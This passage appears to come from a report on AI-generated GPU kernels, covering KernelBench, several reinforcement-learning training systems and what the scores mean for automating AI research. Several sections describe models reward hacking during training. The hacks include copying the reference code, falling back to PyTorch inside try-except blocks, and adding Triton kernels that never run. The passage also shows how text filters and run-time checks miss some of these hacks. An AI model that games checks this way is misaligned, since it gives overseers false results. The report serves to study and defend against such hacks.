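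Training for longer made the model unstable. QwQ-32B always began its reasoning with "Okay," but later in training it produced openings such as "Okay Amigos". About 15 steps after these became more common, some answers turned into repetitive nonsense. Limiting the size of each update delayed this until about step 100.

### How training amplifies a hack

Kevin's training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer with other answers to the same task. An answer's advantage determines how strongly the update promotes or discourages it:

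$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose that 15 of 16 answers fail and the last one copies the PyTorch reference. The copy is correct and about as fast as the baseline, so its reward *r* is 1.3. The mean is *r*/16 and the standard deviation is *r*√15/16, which gives the copy an advantage of

$$A = \frac{r - r/16}{r\sqrt{15}/16} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.9.$$

The size of the reward cancels out of the advantage, so cutting the copy's reward to 0.01 would change nothing if every other answer still got zero. If eight of the 16 answers had earned the same reward, each would have an advantage of only 1. GRPO therefore reinforces a success most strongly when successes are rare, which is also when a genuine kernel is hardest to write. Kevin's multi-turn version compares all 64 turns on a task, so if the only rewarded turn were a first turn, its advantage would be about 7.9.

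*Kevin* reports reward hacking in early experiments with a model of 7 billion parameters. The model copied the reference code, inherited from the reference class without adding anything, or wrapped a broken kernel in a try-except statement that ran PyTorch's version when the kernel failed. It never learned to write kernels. QwQ-32B, a stronger model, produced enough legitimate solutions to learn from, but on Level 2 tasks it often fused only the trivial operations and left the convolution to PyTorch. *Kevin* also counts this as reward hacking, though KernelBench's own rules allow it.

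Their other remedy was a text filter that gives zero to any answer that uses PyTorch's neural-network operators or contains the words `try`, `except` or `pass`. This forces the model to write its own convolutions. But by their description, the filter detects operators by looking for the names of two PyTorch modules, so a matrix multiplication written as `x @ w` would get through. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, described earlier, would also get through because it needs no PyTorch operator.

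### Dr. Kernel: checking which kernels run

A rule that checks an answer's text can easily fail, as it did in the training of an earlier model, AutoTriton. Answers without the marker that identifies a Triton kernel got zero reward, and the model learned to include kernels that the program never calls. *Dr. Kernel*, published in February 2026 by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok and elsewhere, found such hacks in about 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 answers.

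Dr. Kernel's training system records which Triton kernels start on the GPU and marks an answer as wrong if none does. During training, the share of Level 2 answers that were hacks fell from about 20% to 3%. Without the check, the model stopped improving after about 50 steps.

A program can still pass this check by running one trivial kernel and leaving the rest to PyTorch. In one case the model's own kernel took up 0.014% of the GPU time. Dr. Kernel's makers call this "lazy optimization" and treat it as a separate problem from hacking. Their reward for a correct answer is

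$$R = 1 + \min(\text{speedup}, 3) + \frac{\text{time in the model's own kernels}}{\text{total GPU time}}$$

Speed does not always dominate the reward, though they argue that it does because the last term cannot exceed 1. An answer that does little of the work in its own kernels and matches PyTorch's speed earns about 2, while one that does all the work in its own kernels at half the speed earns 2.5. This reward may help the model practise the hard operations, but it also favours slower code. Training also discards most answers in which the model's own kernels take up less than about a third of the running time.

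Dr. Kernel also changes GRPO to compare each answer with the average of the others. With 16 answers, this makes updates only about 7% larger, but the difference grows in later turns, where fewer answers remain. The researchers favor the change because it gives rare successes more weight. It would also give rare hacks more weight, so the method relies on the run-time check.

The 14-billion-parameter version wrote Level 2 kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch eager in 25.6% of its attempts, close to Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 26.7%. Against torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler, the figures were 1.9% and 3.0%, so the compiler could also have provided nearly all of these speedups.

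### CUDA Agent: more tasks, more turns and a coarser reward

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. The researchers, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, had a language model combine PyTorch operations into new tasks and kept 6,000 of them. They removed tasks with constant outputs, which invite hacks, and tasks whose code structure was more than 90% similar to that of a KernelBench task. The kernel-writing model has up to 200 turns to write, compile, test and profile its code.

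Dai and colleagues use a reward with only four values: −1 for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it is more than 5% faster than PyTorch eager, and 3 if it is also more than 5% faster than torch.compile. Their model wrote a kernel for the diagonal-matrix task that ran 73 times as fast as torch.compile, but such a kernel gets no more reward than one that is 6% faster. Limiting the reward this way keeps a few easy tasks from dominating the training. When they used the raw speedup as the reward instead, the share of tasks on which the model beat torch.compile fell from 96.8% to 60.4%.

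To prevent hacking, they locked the test scripts and blocked calls to PyTorch's operators while the program ran. They allowed NVIDIA's libraries for matrix multiplication and convolution.

The final model solved 98.8% of the 250 tasks. Its correct kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 2.11 over torch.compile and 2.60 over eager. It beat torch.compile on 97%, 100% and 90% of the tasks in Levels 1, 2 and 3, which is 96.8% overall. The abstract gives 100%, 100% and 92% for the three levels, which is inconsistent with that overall figure. Before this training, the model, with the same tools, beat torch.compile on 27.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 66.4%.

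That comparison matters because tools alone can raise scores a good deal. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), a paper on kernels for Huawei's AI chips, reports that better error checks, profiling and documentation raised a model's share of correct Level 1 answers from 49% to 71% without further training. CUDA Agent's untrained model already had such tools, so the trained model's improvement over it must come from the training.

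It is less clear how much of the 2.11 reflects better kernels. In Dai and colleagues' Level 3 example, a block of an image-recognition network, the model's code switches on TF32, the main source of inflated speedups in KernelBench-Verified. They don't report how many of the other kernels do the same. In their Level 2 example, a 24-fold speedup comes mostly from algebra. The task multiplies two matrices and then sums each row of the result. The model sums the weights first, which replaces the matrix multiplication with a much smaller calculation.

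### KernelZero: a second model that writes the tasks

A fixed set of training tasks becomes too easy as the model improves. In September 2026, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelZero*, described a pair of models with 7 billion parameters each that avoids this. One model, the Proposer, writes PyTorch tasks, and the other, the Coder, writes kernels for them. If the Coder solves a share *s* of its attempts at a task, the Proposer earns

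$$R = 1 - 2\,|s - 0.5|.$$

The Proposer's reward is highest when the Coder succeeds half the time and zero when the Coder always or never succeeds. With five attempts per task, the Proposer receives 0.8 if the Coder succeeds two or three times. This reward also keeps the Coder away from tasks where a single hack would stand out.

The Coder receives a reward of 1 for a correct kernel, plus up to 0.1 for speed if at least half the attempts in its group are correct. This small bonus becomes a strong signal when every kernel in a group is correct, because the rewards then differ only by speed and GRPO divides by their standard deviation. To prevent hacks, the checking program rejects answers that leave the computation to PyTorch, and the prompt forbids NVIDIA's libraries.

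With one attempt per task, KernelZero wrote correct CUDA kernels for 75.8% of Level 1 tasks and 69.6% of Level 2 tasks, but only 17.6% and 2.4% beat PyTorch eager. In Triton, where the compiler handles more of the low-level work, 43.9% and 65.4% beat it. Most of the improvement in correctness came before reinforcement learning, when the Coder learned from tens of thousands of solutions by a larger model. This training raised its CUDA correctness on Level 2 from 0.4% to 59%, and reinforcement learning added another 10.6 points.

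The three systems' results on Level 2 differ so widely partly because the rules do:

| System | Attempts | Library code allowed | Baseline | Faster than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Kernel*, 14B | Three turns | PyTorch, beside at least one Triton kernel | eager | 49.2% |
| *Dr. Kernel*, 14B | Three turns | As above | torch.compile | 23.5% |
| Dai and colleagues | Best of up to 200 turns | NVIDIA's libraries | torch.compile | 100% |
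| Ke and colleagues, CUDA | One | None | eager | 2.4% |
| Ke and colleagues, Triton | One | None | eager | 65.4% |

Zhang and colleagues expect that re-scoring published results under their stricter rules would substantially change the conclusions.

### Whether the skill is general

CUDA-L1, one of the systems whose kernels Li and colleagues audited, was trained on KernelBench's tasks and then tested on the same tasks. Dai and colleagues object that this is data leakage, and they are right if the aim is to measure skill. Such a result shows that a method can find fast kernels for these 250 programs, but it is little evidence that the method would work on other programs.

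They make the same objection to Kevin, but it is weaker there because Kevin was not trained on its test tasks. Still, about 90 of the 100 follow the Level 2 recipe and use the same short list of operations, so the test mostly measures how well Kevin handles new combinations of familiar operations.

A later retest suggests that Kevin did not simply memorise answers. Ke and colleagues ran it on all of Levels 1 and 2, and a single attempt was correct on 42.8% of Level 1 tasks and 19.0% of Level 2 tasks. Kevin had trained on 180 of these 200 tasks, some of them with larger inputs, so it should have done much better if it had memorised the solutions.

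CUDA Agent filters its training tasks, which removes near-copies of KernelBench's tasks. But the underlying model may have read the originals or solutions to them earlier, since the tasks have been public since early 2025 and Sakana AI's archive contains thousands of attempted solutions. The training tasks are also still fairly similar to the test, because 84% of them chain two PyTorch operations, much like a short Level 2 task.

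Correctness also depends heavily on the kind of task. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) cites results from KernelBenchX, a separate benchmark with 176 tasks in 15 categories. On that benchmark, a task's category explained about three times as much of the variation in correctness as the choice of method did. A high average on KernelBench may therefore not carry over to a different mix of tasks.

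A more convincing test would use tasks from another source. *AdaExplore* (2026) describes a system that learns from its failed kernels. The system practices only on Level 1 tasks and is tested on Levels 2 and 3 and on FlashInfer-Bench, whose tasks come from software that runs language models in production and whose baselines are expert-written kernels.

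## What the scores say about automating AI research

People who study AI R&D automation, meaning AI systems doing the research and engineering that improves AI systems, follow KernelBench. They reason that faster kernels let a company do more training and inference on the chips it already owns. If language models can write such kernels, they could speed up the work that produces better models, and those may write faster kernels still. METR took up KernelBench for this reason. It called kernel writing a concrete bottleneck in AI development and roughly estimated that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

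### How much a faster kernel is worth

The first premise is true but easy to overrate, because a new kernel speeds up only its own share of a program. Suppose that one piece of code takes 30% of a training run and a model doubles its speed. The other 70% takes as long as before, so the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.70 + 0.30/2} = \frac{1}{0.85} \approx 1.18.$$

If code that takes 30% of a run's time becomes twice as fast, the gain for the whole run is worth about as much as 18% more chips. A company with a large data centre would pay a lot for that, but it is much less than the twofold speedup that a benchmark would report for the code alone. Even if the code took no time at all, the run would be only 1/0.70 ≈ 1.43 times as fast.

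The doubling must also be relative to the code the company actually uses. A company that already runs hand-tuned kernels gains nothing from a kernel that beats only PyTorch eager.

Once a kernel is close to the chip's limit, only a change of algorithm can make it much faster, so better models can't keep finding large savings in the same operation on the same chip. New chips and network designs create new opportunities for savings, though, and automated kernel writing could shorten delays like the two years it took to adapt FlashAttention.

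### METR's experiment of February 2025

KernelBench's one-shot scores made the second premise look weak. METR tested it again with much more effort per task.

METR first added 14 tasks, called Level 5, because Level 3 consists mostly of designs from the mid-2010s. Five of the new tasks come from DeepSeek-V3, then the most capable open language model, and two from Llama. The others come from image and video generators and from state space models, a family of alternatives to the Transformer. METR shrank the networks to fit on one GPU.

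It then built KernelAgent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model and tests the code it writes. The agent keeps eight attempts running at once. When one finishes, the agent picks a starting point from the finished kernels and the original code, based partly on their speedups, and asks the model to improve on it. Most models got 300 attempts per task, while OpenAI's o1, which cost eight times as much, got 40.

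METR scored kernels by the geometric mean of the best speedup on each task. The kernels from the original KernelBench experiments scored 1.05. With KernelAgent, the same three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) reached 1.81. The newly released o3-mini also reached 1.81 on its own, and the best kernels from all the models together reached 2.01.

METR spent up to $35, compared with about $1 in the original experiments. Optimising a program with o3-mini paid for itself if the program would otherwise run for more than about 27 hours on an H100. At a speedup of 1.81, a 27-hour run takes about 15 hours, so the optimisation cost about as much as 12 hours on the chip. Human kernel engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring them makes sense only for programs that run far longer.

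The first scores wrongly suggested that these models could barely speed up PyTorch code. A safety evaluation can underestimate a model in the same way if the evaluators spend less effort on it than its users will. Even 1.81 was not the limit, since speedups were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts. When METR trained GPT-4o further on 1,200 of the best solutions from Levels 1 to 3, the model closed almost all of its gap to o3-mini on Level 5. METR's whole project took about four engineer-weeks. More attempts alone can also help a great deal. The model that Ke and colleagues trained solves about three quarters of Level 1 tasks in CUDA with one attempt and all of them with ten.

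METR changed the number of attempts, the feedback, the prompts and the choice of programming language at once, so its experiment can't show how much each contributed. About a fifth of the best solutions contained no CUDA or Triton and only rearranged the PyTorch code. Picking the fastest of 300 attempts also favours any faulty kernel that passes the checks. METR discarded the suspicious results it found but kept the loose tolerance of 0.01.

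### Why METR did not call kernel engineering automated

METR warned readers not to infer that models could do the work of human kernel engineers. KernelBench starts from plain PyTorch, whereas large companies start from highly optimised CUDA, and METR thinks this makes the benchmark much easier. Every task runs on a single GPU, so none involves the communication between chips that large models need. The tasks also leave out training. No human engineers attempted the same tasks, so it is unclear how good a speedup of 1.81 is by professional standards.

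The agents also used far fewer resources than leading laboratories do. METR estimated that these laboratories put around five engineer-years into optimising inference for each model architecture, some 100,000 times the resources its agents used. The comparison with experts is therefore hard to interpret, because the agents had not matched the laboratories' work but nobody had tried giving them comparable resources.

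Stronger evidence against the agents of early 2025 is that they failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2, one of the best open-source kernels, to new constraints. METR thought an agent of this design would probably never write such sophisticated kernels, partly because the models could not produce long enough answers.

### Stanford's fast kernels of May 2025

Three months later, a Stanford group came across better kernels while generating training data. Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025), in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)*, took ten Level 1 tasks, changed their sizes so that the fixed time needed to start a kernel became negligible, and ran o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. The models wrote optimisation ideas in ordinary language, then turned each idea into several kernels. The fastest kernels became starting points for the next round. The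 researchers wanted variety because a model that keeps revising one kernel tends to get stuck on small changes.

They published five of the results, all timed on an L40S:

| Operation | Speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 101.3% |
| Softmax | 111.8% |
| Convolution | 179.9% |
| Convolution, ReLU and max-pooling | 290.1% |
| LayerNorm | 484.4% |

In the convolution task, PyTorch took 1.41 milliseconds and the first AI-written kernel took 7.02. The largest early gain came from turning the convolution into a 16-bit matrix multiplication on the Tensor Cores, which cut the time from 7.54 to 3.46 milliseconds. By the sixth round of revision, the kernel took 1.37 milliseconds. The system had human help in the fourth round, when the researchers wrote the idea themselves and supplied a good matrix-multiplication kernel that the system had generated earlier.

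As in KernelBench, PyTorch calculated in FP32 (32-bit numbers) while the new kernels could use fewer bits, so part of the convolution's advantage may come from lower precision. Developers mostly run large models in 16 bits or fewer, so beating 32-bit code is weak evidence about the kernels they depend on.

The LayerNorm result has another explanation, which is that PyTorch's kernel was slow on this input shape. LayerNorm rescales numbers to a standard mean and spread. No correct kernel can run faster than the chip allows, so if the new kernel was 4.84 times as fast, PyTorch's must have been running at no more than about a fifth of the possible speed. Specialists have tuned matrix multiplication for years, which left no similar weakness to exploit, and the gain there was only 1.3%. Matching PyTorch was still a clear advance on the first KernelBench results, in which models usually fell far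 short of it on this operation.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Correctness on KernelBench no longer separates the best models well. Wizwand's *Kernel Generation on KernelBench Level 3 (Hard)*, a page that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 with correct kernels on 98% of tasks and kernels faster than the baseline on 62%, using a framework called Kernel-Smith. In early 2025, o1 scored 56% and 12% with one attempt per task.

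Level 1 has little speed left to gain either. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, which is unrelated to METR's agent of the same name, feeds hardware measurements back to a team of AI agents. Its Level 1 kernels averaged 1.56 times the speed of torch.compile's and were faster on 65 of the 100 tasks. They reached 89% of the speed that an H100 allows, so by that measure further tuning could make them only about 12% faster.

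GPT-5.5's mean speedup of 0.88 in KernelBench-Verified looks poor by comparison, but that test gave no feedback and used a faster baseline.

Newer benchmarks address several of the gaps that METR listed. One of them, kernelbench.com, has a confusingly similar name but no connection with Stanford's benchmark. A single engineer runs it outside his day job, according to his funding application on Manifund. He scores agents by the fraction of the hardware limit they reach, so a slow reference can't inflate their scores. For the matrix multiplication with a limit of 0.138 milliseconds, a kernel that takes 0.2 milliseconds would reach 69%, however long PyTorch takes.

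The site's Hard track has six problems on three types of GPU. In its Mega track, models write megakernels, which do the work of many kernels in a single launch and are much more ambitious than most KernelBench answers. Claude Fable 5 wrote the first genuine one there. It ran 18.7 times as fast as the reference, though here too the reference may be slow. A planned third track will test communication between eight H100s.

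AMD's *AgentKernelArena* includes a category of tasks that start from an existing Triton kernel instead of plain PyTorch. On the 44 tasks that AMD ran, this category was the hardest for every agent. The result supports METR's suspicion that PyTorch starting code makes kernel benchmarks easier.

Most GPU programmers also work inside large codebases, where a new kernel has to work with the existing code. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 417 changes that developers made to 30 GPU software projects, including Triton and TensorFlow. A model receives the old code and a description of the problem, and the project's own tests check its solution. Over half the tasks involve two or more programming languages, and more than a quarter require edits to more than four files. The best set-ups, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex tool, solved 58.3% and 58.0% of the tasks.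 Only a small subset of the tasks measures speed, so the scores mainly reflect whether a model can make a correct change.

With enough computing power, search now goes well beyond METR's 300 attempts. In *CompoundingKernel*, Dumoulin (2026) ran more than a thousand agents at once on SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark of 235 problems for NVIDIA's B200 chip. The agents saw no reference kernels, and on 209 of the problems their code ran 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. The rate of reliable measurements limited progress, not the number of agents, and one repair to the testing process raised the rate of evaluations 3.6-fold.

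Companies are using such systems. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes how Databricks, which sells data and AI software, built agents that write and validate kernels for running models.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This pilot had no group without AI, so it measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans whom METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

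### An early sign or an easy case

One can read this history as an early sign of AI R&D automation. In under two years, models went from mostly failing at a specialist's job to doing much of it cheaply, and broader measurements now support this reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal company data. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speedup came from kernels.

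Kernels alone can't have caused the doubling. If AI caused all of it and research tasks happen one after another, the formula for the training run implies that AI sped up tasks that used to take at least half of the time. At the low end of METR's range, a little under a quarter would be enough.

Kernels may still matter more than one would expect from their share of the working hours. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether extra research labour keeps helping when the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. He thinks that the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims of a bottleneck, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Faster kernels would ease that shortage by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

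Alternatively, kernel writing may be an unusually easy case, because a computer can grade every attempt. Much of AI research can't be graded so quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, it saw a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D. Owen (2026) answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

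The second reading fits the KernelBench results better. They show large, real progress on research tasks that a machine can grade, but they are poor evidence about choosing what to study or judging whether an experiment was worth running. Even grading kernels still needs people. The engineer behind kernelbench.com asked for $15,000 to run his benchmark for six months, a third of it for his own time, which he spends mostly on checking the winning kernels for cheating.
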